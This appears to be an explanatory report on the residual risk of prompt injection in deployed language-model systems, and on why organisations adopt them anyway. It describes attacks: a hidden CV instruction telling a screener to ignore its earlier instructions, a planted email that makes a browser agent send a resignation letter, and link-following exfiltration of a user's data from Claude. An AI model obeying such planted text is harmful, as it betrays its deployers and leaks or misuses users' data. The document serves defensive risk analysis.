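# Deploying language models in customer service and business processes while prompt injection remains unsolved

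## What prompt injection is and why some of the risk remains

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system that runs ChatGPT and many customer service chatbots. The attacker gets the model to read untrusted text that changes its behaviour against the wishes of those who deployed it. The term dates from 2022. OWASP, a non-profit project that ranks software security risks, has put prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language-model applications since 2023, according to *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct such texts. No known defence removes the risk. Organisations still deploy the models in customer chat, hiring and finance, so each has to judge how much risk remains and whether to accept it.

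### Instructions and outside text in one prompt

The deployer, the organisation that puts a model to work, usually buys access to it from a vendor and steers it with instructions in ordinary language. Each time a message or document comes in, the application combines it with the instructions into a single text, the prompt, and sends that to the model. The application then shows the model's answer to someone or acts on it.

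David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (the British government's cyber security agency), gives an example from recruiting in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the agency published on 8 December 2025. A recruiter's application tells a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and adds each candidate's CV below that instruction. One candidate's CV includes a line, invisible to human readers, that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model follows that line, the candidate gets the interview just by submitting a CV, without breaking into any system.

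Damianakis and Psounis divide what the model reads into the deployer's standing instructions, the user's message, and data such as retrieved documents, web pages or emails. In a direct injection, the attacker types the hostile text to the model as the user's message, as when a shopper gets a shop's chatbot to grant an unearned discount. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in data the model later reads, as the job candidate did. Many deployments face both kinds, since a support assistant reads both the customer's messages and any attachments. An injection can do more harm when the system is an agent, in which the model chooses and carries out actions through tools. Tools are functions the model can call, for instance to look up an order, issue a refund or send an email.

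Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's own safety training, meant to get content that the vendor trained the model to refuse, and an injection as an attack that overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Making a support chatbot recommend a competitor is only an injection, because the model has no safety training against naming competitors. If a model is running without a deployer's instructions, coaxing forbidden content out of it is only a jailbreak. Some attacks are both. The distinction matters to deployers because a vendor's work against jailbreaks does not necessarily protect a deployer's own rules, which the vendor has never seen.

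### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security staff who meet prompt injection for the first time tend to think they recognise it, because it resembles SQL injection, a flaw that has affected websites for nearly thirty years. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A site with a surname search box might build its query by pasting whatever the visitor types into a half-written SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can then complete the command in a way the developer never intended, and read or alter the whole database.

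Developers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, also called a prepared statement. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) explains that the developer fixes the command in advance, with placeholders for the data, and the visitor's text only ever fills a placeholder. If the placeholder is for a surname, the database treats whatever the visitor types as a surname. On David C's account, this works because the database engine already distinguishes commands, which it executes, from data, which it stores or compares. A parameterised query makes the application respect that distinction.

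A language model makes no such distinction. It takes the text so far, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), appends it and repeats. The deployer's instruction and the candidate's CV both affect the prediction because both are part of that text, and there is no placeholder to keep the CV separate. David C concludes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as developers can mitigate SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases and few of those sites had defences, and it took a decade of breaches to change developers' habits. Companies are at a similar point now, building language models into most applications, but prompt injection has no equivalent fix that they could adopt later.

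David C instead suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. For example, a customer who cannot issue a refund might mislead the company's agent into issuing one. Developers can repair a confused deputy in ordinary software, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", meaning that no repair inside the model reliably settles whose request it is acting on. The sensible aim is then to make confusion rarer and less harmful.

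All this is an argument from how the models work, and David C hedges it accordingly. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn it into a proof. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "approve" becomes the same list whether the deployer or the candidate wrote it. Later layers of the model adjust those numbers according to context. Suppose an ideal observer sees one such representation and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

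$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9 the observer is still wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on refusals and tool calls, and that a finite amount of training cannot check the endless ways of encoding one message. They conclude that no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee perfect prevention.

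The proof is narrower than that makes it sound. It assumes the overlap in the later layers, which are the ones that matter. The property it shows to be unattainable is that text with the same meaning always produces the same decision, however the writer encodes it. This is a slightly odd standard, since a model that consistently obeyed every planted instruction would meet it, while one that failed once in a billion attempts would not. The theorem is therefore a reason to distrust any vendor who promises a guarantee from the model alone, but it doesn't establish how large the remaining risk is.

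### Three partial defences

Language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C names three lines of research that try to add one: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritize instructions over data, and marking which text is data.

Detection puts a filter, often a second and smaller model, between the outside world and the main one. It catches known attacks, but a list of bad phrases can cover only a tiny fraction of possible injections, which Damianakis and Psounis put at around $10^{250}$ for those only fifty tokens long. As Red Hat points out, a filter also has to be fast and is therefore less capable than the model behind it, so an attacker can wrap an instruction in a puzzle or role-play that only the stronger model can decode. A filter as capable as the main model would slow down every request and add to its cost. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents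 to resist prompt injection* (2026) also describes injections that read like routine office correspondence, and compares spotting them to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

A vendor can train a model to rank its sources, so that the deployer's instructions outrank the user's message and a web page or email has no authority at all. Marking supports this ranking by wrapping each piece of text in a label that shows where it came from. Well-written software can keep outside text inside its label, but it cannot ensure that the model treats the text accordingly.

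*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a way to measure this. The researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different labels (such as user, tool output and the model's own reasoning) and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label was in force. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening. With correct labels, the classifier gave the passages of model reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. With no labels, it gave them 83%. When the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as user text, it still gave those passages an 85% probability of being reasoning and only a 2% probability of being user text.

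The model had been identifying the speaker by how the text sounded. The detailed case study used one small open model, but the researchers got similar results on others. In a separate set of 1,000 attacks on agents, the success rate rose with the amount of confusion the classifier had measured beforehand. This explains why ranking and marking reduce the risk without eliminating it. Both depend on the model recognizing who is speaking, and an attacker who writes in the right style can interfere with that recognition without changing any labels.

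### OpenAI's concession and the case for optimism

Vendors have said much of this themselves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns an agent that operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI had trained another model to attack this agent, and that model planted an email containing instructions in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained the agent against the newly found attacks and released the update, but it compared prompt injection to online scams and called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It was still optimistic that continual testing and retraining can materially reduce the real-world risk.

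The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected to the comparison with scams. It argued that organisations can train people against social engineering, whereas a technical fix for prompt injection is OpenAI's job, so the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. That seems fair as a point about blame, but the comparison holds up better as a guide to design, because companies have always employed people whom a caller might fool and have capped the refunds those people can give.

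There is a more hopeful view, on which better training will make the remaining risk too small to matter. Its best recent support comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, published in October. The strongest earlier open method showed a model an input containing an injection along with two answers, one that did the intended task and one that obeyed the attacker, and trained it to prefer the first. To preserve the model's general ability, the method also held it close to its original self. But the original model, given an injected input, tends to obey the injection, so this part of the training pulled towards the very fault it was meant to remove. Chen and colleagues changed the target. Their model learns to stay close to what the original would have done had the injection not been there:

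$$\pi_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = \pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

They can compute the right-hand side because they made the injected examples and still have the clean versions. They also trained on much stronger attacks, using an automated search to pick the best of 240 candidates. In a test on agent tasks, the attacker had 800 tries at each task. Attacks succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for the earlier method, and the model showed no noticeable loss of ability on ordinary work.

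That is a large improvement, but the researchers assume a benign user and a hostile environment, and they leave out direct injection. The result is relevant to the CV screener, but much less so to a public customer service chat, where the person typing may be the attacker.

Vendors report even lower figures. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios with its Opus 5 model. Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed the problem since 2022, noted in August that none of 720 attempts had succeeded in a test Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent. He wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month he relayed a researcher's claim that an attack on the same product worked 80% of the time, though it relied on a malicious file and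 not, strictly, on the model following planted instructions.

The other hope is a new kind of model. Red Hat favours a technique called ASIDE, which applies a fixed mathematical rotation to the numbers representing data, so that the model represents "approve" in a CV differently from "approve" in an instruction. The application decides which text to rotate, so an attacker cannot forge the result by writing in a certain style. The model still has to learn what the rotation means, and Red Hat calls the technique promising but not yet perfect. The theorem by Pant and colleagues exempts only designs that enforce the separation, such as those that process trusted and untrusted text separately or use a mechanism outside the model to decide which actions to allow.

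In January 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, on Schneier on Security, that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible while commands and untrusted text share one channel. By the end of July, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prevention is impossible in the general case, but that blocking in specific cases is getting much better. A deployer can therefore expect the chance of a successful attack to keep falling, but has no grounds for planning as if it were zero.

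### Four responses to a risk

Risk managers have four standard responses to a risk, and the recruiter with the CV screener can use any of them. The recruiter can avoid the risk by keeping the model away from CVs, as David C suggests when the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system. The recruiter can reduce it by making attacks less likely to work or by limiting what a successful attack can do, for instance by having a person read every CV the model approves. Insurance or a contract with the vendor may transfer some of the financial loss to someone else. The recruiter can also accept the risk and keep using the model.

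Safeguards rarely reduce a risk to zero, and there is good reason to think they cannot do so for prompt injection. Residual risk is the risk left after the chosen safeguards are in place. Risk acceptance is a decision to proceed with a known residual risk. Acceptance is formal when a named person records it. That person should be the risk owner, who has the authority to accept the risk and is responsible for the consequences. Acceptance is tacit when nobody records it, as when a hiring team hears about hidden text in CVs and leaves its CV screener running.

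## Why organisations deploy before the risk is fixed

Some organisations that run a language model have weighed the remaining risk and formally accepted it, while others have carried on without doing so. Nobody has good counts of either group, but figures on how many organisations use AI, what return they get and what protection they buy help to test six explanations for going ahead. Organisations may expect the savings to outweigh the losses, fear that rivals will overtake them, or have seen few large losses elsewhere. The AI may have come with other software without anyone choosing it. Decision-makers may misunderstand prompt injection, or someone else may bear part of the loss. Several of these explanations can apply to the same organisation.

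### How many organisations use AI

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, a figure Goldman Sachs economists took from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. He also reports that 28.2% expect to use AI within six months, which probably includes those already using it. Use is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

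Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones, because the Census Bureau changed its survey question that month. It had asked about AI in producing goods or services and now asks about AI in any business function, as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains. Under the new wording, between 17% and 20% of businesses reported using AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). So use has grown by at least five percentage points since the spring.

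Other surveys give far higher numbers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89% of the 1,719 people the consultancy McKinsey surveyed in May and June said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function. The gap is mostly due to who answered. The Census Bureau surveys employers of every size, and most employers are small, while more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 117,000 Census responses from last winter (a response rate of around 10%). It finds that only 18% of firms used AI, but the share rises to 32% when larger employers are given more weight.

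These numbers measure adoption, not how many systems an attacker could exploit. A firm whose marketing team drafts slogans with a chatbot counts as a user, and Bonney and colleagues found that sales and marketing was the most common use. The growth in agents is more relevant. Among the large companies McKinsey surveyed, the share using agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22%.

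### Expected savings

The simplest explanation is that organisations expect a model to save more money than attacks on it will cost. The savings should be easiest to show in customer service, where companies pay people to answer the same questions thousands of times. Service managers are spending as if they expect those savings. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 of them in April and May and found that their AI spending had grown by 38% while their total budgets had grown by 2%. Some of that money comes out of labour costs. In an earlier survey of 321 service leaders, from autumn 2025, Gartner (2026) found that 31% had made or were planning frontline layoffs in response to AI by early 2027.

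The returns so far are much weaker than the spending. In July Gartner (2026) reported that service departments had put a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets into AI, the largest share among the ten business functions it assessed. Only 24% of service leaders could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI. Across business as a whole, 37% of respondents to McKinsey's survey credited AI with any effect on operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Only 14% said AI had helped to shrink their workforce over the past year, compared with 32% who had expected it to a year earlier.

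This doesn't show that the deployments lose money. A saving in one department can be too small to notice in a company's accounts. Among McKinsey's respondents whose organisations use AI in service operations, nearly four in ten reported that costs there had fallen, mostly by 10% or less. Gartner's test is also demanding, since it covers all of a department's uses of AI together. Gartner and McKinsey both sell advice on getting better returns, so they have some interest in finding that most companies need it.

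Still, the figures suggest that most deployers haven't compared the savings with the expected losses from attacks and found the savings larger. Most of them can't yet find the savings in their profits. If the comparison were driving their decisions, many should be cutting back, yet 60% of McKinsey's respondents expect their organisations to invest more next year. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis which found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. Estimates of the expected losses are even harder to find than estimates of the savings. The explanation therefore holds up best if it means that organisations hope the savings will be larger.

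Gartner bases its explanation for the poor returns in customer service on a survey of 3,566 customers. They were about three times more likely to take a service problem to an outside AI tool than to the company's chatbot, and use of company chatbots had not changed significantly since 2022. Gartner suggests that companies build assistants that can take actions such as booking an appointment or updating an account. This may well increase the savings, but it also raises the expected losses, because the assistant could then take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers.

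### Pressure from rivals

A company that doubts the savings may still deploy because its competitors are doing so. In October 2025, 91% of 321 service leaders told Gartner (2026) that their executives were pressing them to implement AI. The figure doesn't show whether that pressure came from fear of rivals, hope of savings or fashion.

The clearest evidence about competition comes from a different field, computer security. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks, across 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. One engineer, whose team already used language models, said that the "pressure to adopt is immense" and that there was no turning back. Thurner and colleagues had not planned to discuss prompt injection as a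 risk, but many interviewees brought up attacks on the models anyway, and one stressed that no reliable defence exists yet. Many were still strongly willing to adopt the models because they thought competition left them little choice.

The participants know about the flaw and go ahead regardless, which makes them an important case, but they may not be typical. The researchers recruited people with experience of language models, who are probably keener on the technology than their colleagues, and most worked in Western Europe. Security teams also have to keep pace with attackers who use AI, and a shop's support desk faces nothing closely comparable.

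There is much less evidence that companies lose business by waiting to deploy. Three-quarters of US establishments do not use AI, and most of those say it does not apply to their operations, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. If customers seldom use company chatbots, a rival's chatbot will not draw many of them away. A rival with lower costs could undercut on price, but the evidence about returns suggests that few have saved enough to do so. The fear of losing business may be greater than the threat, at least for now, but it would still be a real cause of deployment.

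### Few large public losses

Managers can find few companies that prompt injection has ruined. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the list of risks that OWASP published in August 2026, in which practitioners again put prompt injection first. If OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten.

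OWASP says that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database and the count understates the danger. Invicti, a company that sells security testing, goes further and takes the low counts to mean that the defences are working. Defences may explain part of the low count, but it would also be low if attackers had little to gain so far, if deployers failed to notice attacks, or if victims kept quiet. OWASP's account also does not fit well with survey evidence that only about a third of organisations have bought dedicated defences, although vendors' training and ordinary limits on access could be stopping some attacks.

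Few managers have seen prompt injection harm a competitor. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (December 2025), Willison asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without headline-grabbing examples of real economic harm. His worry is reasonable, because developers were slow to respond to SQL injection.

Documented examples are accumulating, however. *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how OWASP's 2025 report on agents listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition lists published software flaws, vendors' warnings and breach reports. Researchers often report flaws before anyone exploits them, so a published flaw does not necessarily mean that a company suffered a loss. Even so, if companies were comfortable mainly because there were few examples, some hesitation should be visible by now. Large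 companies have instead expanded their use of agents. The losses may still be too small to deter them, or the lack of losses may never have been the main reason they were comfortable.

### AI that nobody chose to deploy

Often nobody made a decision about the particular system that is at risk, although the reasons above assume that somebody did. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers use AI for their tasks in 23% of US firms, while 18% of firms use it in a business function, and that workers sometimes use it without formal adoption by the firm. Subtracting one figure from the other does not give the rate of unapproved use, because some firms formally adopt AI but their workers don't use it. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that employees even forward company data to their private email to paste it into ChatGPT.

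Companies also get AI as a new feature in software they already pay for. Michael Chui, a McKinsey fellow who worked on its survey, comments that companies increasingly treat chatbots as a necessary cost of doing business, like office software. Companies rarely assess the risk of each new feature in office software, but a new feature may come with a lot of access. A security tester in Thurner and colleagues' study found a misconfigured Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, that let the tester see every employee's salary. No injection was involved, but an injected instruction could have used the same access.

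This explains tacit acceptance in email and office work well, but it explains very little in customer service, where a company has to connect the model to its orders and accounts before it is much use, and where managers are spending an eighth of their budgets on AI. Many companies are also deliberately building their own tools. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because AI coding tools let it build the same thing itself.

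Unapproved use and prompt injection are slightly different problems. An employee who pastes a customer list into a personal chatbot account has leaked it without an attacker's help. The risk of injection grows when a tool reads an inbox or a web page on its own and can then act, and such access more often comes with a product the employer has approved.

### Misunderstanding the flaw

Some people who approve these systems do not understand what they are approving. One engineer in Thurner and colleagues' study admitted to using language models daily without fully understanding them, and a security tester said that even technical people "expect it to do things it can't". A security chief warned of a false sense of security. Almost all the interviewees thought an organisation could easily deal with data leaks by running the model on its own servers. That keeps data away from the vendor, but the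 model is still a target, as one tester pointed out, and a planted email works just as well against it.

Familiar comparisons can also mislead. In *AI Security Statistics 2026*, Cankurt (2026) calls prompt injection "the SQL injection of the AI era" but adds that it is hard to defend against. A reader who remembers how developers dealt with SQL injection may still expect an equivalent fix, the inference David C warned against.

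Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because well-informed organisations deploy too. OpenAI offers its browser agent despite what it has conceded about the flaw. Many of the security staff who volunteered their worries about injection were already using the models. Misunderstanding probably affects how organisations deploy more than whether they do. A manager who thinks a filter has solved the problem has little reason to limit what the model can access.

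### What readiness surveys measure

The most quoted figure on protection comes from a survey that VentureBeat, a technology news site, published in December 2025, the week of OpenAI's concession. VentureBeat asked 100 technical decision-makers, at companies from start-ups to those with more than 10,000 employees, whether their organisation had "purchased and implemented dedicated solutions for prompt filtering and abuse detection". Of those who answered, 34.7% said yes, and the other 65.3% said no or couldn't confirm it.

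The sample is small, and 34.7% cannot be a share of exactly 100 answers, though it could be 34 out of 98. A random sample of 98 decision-makers would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, but VentureBeat doesn't indicate that the sample was random. It also doesn't give the date of the survey.

The survey is weak evidence that decision-makers misunderstand the flaw, because it asked what companies had bought rather than how well they were protected. A company that had bought a weak filter and let its agent issue unlimited refunds would answer yes. A company that had bought nothing, but whose ordinary code stopped the agent refunding more than $50, would be safer and still answer no. So the 65.3% are not all unprotected, and the 34.7% are not necessarily ready. VentureBeat adds that most of those without such products had no clear plan to buy any, but concedes that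 its data cannot explain why. Tight budgets, immature projects and confidence in existing safeguards would all produce the same answers.

Other surveys come from companies with something to sell. Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained* cites a finding by Cisco that 83% of organisations plan to deploy agents but only 29% feel ready to do so securely, and both companies sell security products. Cankurt cites the same figures but dates them to 2025, while Vectra AI attributes them to Cisco's 2026 report. Neither describes the sample. Feeling ready is also an odd measure, because the people who understand the problem best may feel least ready.

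*2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) concludes that adoption has outpaced security in practically every dimension measured. It draws on what software from Orca Security, which sells cloud security, observed in the systems of more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. This data is better in one respect, because it doesn't rely on people guessing about their own employer. But Orca chose what to measure, and it has a commercial reason to choose measures on which its customers fall short.

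Together, these surveys make it likely that many organisations deploy before they have settled on safeguards, but they do not support a precise figure.

### The claim that 73% of deployments are vulnerable

VentureBeat's number often appears beside a second one, from Vectra AI, which says security audits found prompt injection in more than 73% of the live AI systems they examined. Vectra AI credits the finding to OWASP but names no OWASP document. Prem AI's *Prompt Injection Attacks in 2025* makes nearly the same claim and also credits OWASP.

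Other publications attribute the 73% figure to different sources. Cankurt, who promises a primary source for every statistic, credits SQ Magazine, while AI for Orgs' *AI Security Threat Report* (2026) credits Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*. The figure was already circulating by 10 January 2026, when a blog post called *The Hidden Attack Surface* (2026) stated without qualification that 73% of production systems are vulnerable.

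The 73% figure has at least three supposed origins, and the attribution to OWASP does not trace back to an audit. OWASP's ranking of risks could not have produced the figure by itself, because somebody would have had to test a set of deployments and count the failures. An audit firm may once have done this for its own clients, and the details may have been lost as people copied the result. There is probably no original OWASP source, and a risk assessment should leave the figure out.

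A figure for the share of deployments vulnerable to prompt injection would be hard to use even with a source. No known defence removes the risk, so in one sense every deployment that reads outside text is vulnerable and the figure should be near 100%. Any lower figure depends on which attacks the auditors tried, how many attempts they made and what they counted as success. The figure would also give equal weight to a CV screener that can be manipulated into recommending an interview and an agent that can be manipulated into emailing out the customer database.

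### Losses that fall on other people

A deployer may also go ahead because it will not bear the whole loss. If a candidate hides an instruction in a CV and the model screening it grants an interview, the employer loses an hour or so. A better candidate may lose the job, and will probably never find out why. If a prompt injection makes a support agent give away customers' addresses, the customers suffer first, and the company suffers only to the extent that they notice, leave or sue. An employer that counts only its own losses can reasonably conclude that the CV screener is worth having, even where the total harm exceeds the saving.

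Vendors can also pass risk on to their customers. OpenAI advises users of its browser agent to stay logged out of sites where possible, check each confirmation request carefully and avoid broad instructions. VentureBeat interprets this as OpenAI pushing significant responsibility back onto companies and users. Responsibility is often unclear inside companies too. One security chief asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake.

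This explanation is plausible, and economists would expect something like it, but there is little direct evidence that it accounts for companies' decisions. Deployers do bear some losses in full, such as unearned refunds, and people in Thurner and colleagues' study worried that a model's errors would damage their reputation and drive customers away. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing how tightly companies limit an agent's refunds, which come out of the company's own money, with how tightly they limit its access to customers' records. Much stricter limits on refunds would suggest that companies guard most closely against the losses they bear themselves. How much of the other losses deployers also bear depends on their liability under contracts and in court.

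### Normalisation of deviance

The six explanations mostly concern the decision to deploy. The security researcher Johann Rehberger addresses what happens afterwards, in an argument that Willison relayed in December 2025. Rehberger borrows the term "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who coined it in her study of the Challenger disaster. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, but the shuttle had returned safely each time, and the organisation came to treat the damage as acceptable. In January 1986 Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning, a seal failed and all seven crew members died.

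Rehberger sees the same pattern in how companies treat language models. They know that a model's output is unreliable, particularly when an attacker can influence its input, yet they let that output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong. Over time they become less careful or drop human checks because "it worked last time", taking the lack of a successful attack as proof that the system is secure.

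Some of the interviews by Thurner and colleagues fit Rehberger's claim about whole organisations. One manager predicted that people would get used to the tool and "skip the review, because it's easier, right?", then skip it again, until the model was making decisions that nobody had noticed handing over. A few interviewees admitted that they already don't always check a model's output, and the study lists growing trust, time pressure and fatigue among the causes. But this evidence concerns individuals' habits in one kind of workplace, so it isn't enough to support a claim about whole organisations.

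A good reply to Rehberger is that carrying on can be rational when the damage is limited. One analyst in the same study favoured letting a model lock suspicious accounts automatically. An administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day, and acting too late would be worse. OWASP's advice also assumes that deployment will continue. It recommends designing the system in the expectation that attackers will eventually get past the model, and restricting what the model can do when that happens. A company that follows this advice and carries on after a year without losses isn't deceiving itself.

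How much does an uneventful record actually prove? Suppose that each conversation with a support agent has the same small chance $p$ of causing a loss, independently of the others. The chance of getting through $n$ conversations without one is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

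After 10,000 conversations without a loss from prompt injection, a company can be fairly confident that the rate of such losses is below 3 in 10,000. At a million conversations a year, that could still mean up to 300 losses. If ordinary code caps each loss at $50, they would cost at most $15,000 in total, but the clean record offers little reassurance if a single loss could expose the whole customer database.

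The formula also assumes that losses are independent, which isn't true when one attacker can find a method that works and repeat it thousands of times overnight, or post it for others to use. Refunds therefore need a cap on the total as well as on each one. Similarly, the analyst's account locks are harmless as occasional mistakes, but much less so if an attacker can lock out every member of staff at once. And if nobody has yet made a serious attempt on the system, its record is no evidence of how it would fare against one. Challenger's earlier safe flights were misleading in a similar way, because none of them had taken off in weather as cold as on the day of its final launch.

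A company that has limited the damage an attack can do and one that has only been lucky can look identical from outside for years, but their records would differ. The first company should have a worst case written down before launch and limits in code that keep losses below it. It would test the system and read its logs to find attacks, and it would investigate near misses instead of counting them as successes for the safeguards. It would also have stated in advance what would make it switch the model off.

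The most useful evidence is probably how the agent's powers have grown. A company that raised the refund limit after new tests or a new safeguard had a reason that bears on the risk, but raising it because six months had passed without trouble is the drift Rehberger describes. The monthly share of outputs that staff check before they take effect would be just as useful. A company might sensibly lower that share for low-value requests, but if it has fallen from 90% to 20% and nobody remembers deciding on it, the company has accepted a larger risk without assessing it.

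## Working out what a deployment exposes

To write down its worst case before launch, a company can start with three lists: everyone who can put text in front of the model, the private data the model can reach, and everything it can send or change. Making these lists takes more knowledge of the business than of language models, but somebody has to check them against the system's real settings. The tester who could read every employee's salary through Copilot had access that presumably nobody meant to grant.

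The list of actions should show what the model can finish alone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, calls this the "maximum completed effect", meaning the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision. Its example is an assistant that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person approves each reply, the assistant can't email anyone by itself. But it has already read the sensitive records, and the approval doesn't stop it from leaking them by another route open to it. Marking the irreversible actions, such as sending out confidential information, also helps.

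### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) combined the three lists into a single test for data theft. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. Suppose a stranger emails an assistant and asks it to forward its owner's password reset messages. The stranger's email is the untrusted text, the inbox holds the private data, and forwarding sends it out. The theft fails if the assistant lacks any one of these.

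A company that approves tools one at a time can miss the danger that comes from combining them. When someone demonstrates a data theft, vendors usually block the route the data took, but Willison points out that they can't do this for customers who connect tools from different suppliers themselves.

The tools that can send data out of a deployment are often hard to recognise. Willison includes any tool that can request a web page, load an image or show the user a link, since stolen text can travel inside a web address. A tool for reading web pages would be easy to overlook. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a demonstration by Ayush Paul that used such a tool to extract data from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Anthropic had restricted which addresses Claude could open, but Claude could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with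 a page for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

The lethal trifecta test is too lax about harms other than data theft. It can pass an agent that pays refunds to fraudsters or deletes records, because such an agent may never send private data anywhere. It is also too strict for many companies, because it rules out the agents they most want. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar observes that agents already at work in companies often have all three properties. The result is also the same whether attacks succeed half the time or once in a million attempts, and whether the private data is a delivery date or the payroll. After Anthropic's coding agent withstood all 720 attacks in an evaluation the company had commissioned, Thariq Shihipar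 of Anthropic wrote that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". If such results hold up, the test will seem too strict for more deployments, though a successful attack could still steal just as much.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's test from theft to harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises that an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

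- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering anything outside the conversation, such as a customer's record or bank balance. A new session begins when the agent starts again without the earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check.

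Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads untrusted mail (A), has access to sensitive data (B) and can send mail (C). An instruction hidden in spam could make this assistant forward the whole inbox. The developer can remove A by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, B by running it in a test environment with no sensitive data, or C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent's properties can also change during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

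A customer service assistant can't give up A, because its job is to read strangers' messages. To run unsupervised, it would have to give up B or C, but an assistant that issues refunds needs both. The rule therefore requires supervision for every such assistant, however small the refunds, so the company saves less labour than it hoped. Meta concedes that some valuable uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background work where human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

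The rule can also be too lax. Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025) objected in *Prompt injection* that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without accessing private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters, so an agent without B can only change things in places like an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

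Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the result depend on what a company considers sensitive. A company that takes "sensitive" to mean personal data could leave its refund system off the list and conclude that its assistant passes. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't deal with misinformation in an agent's answers, and that a design can follow the rule and still fail if people approve requests blindly.

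### The worst-case rule

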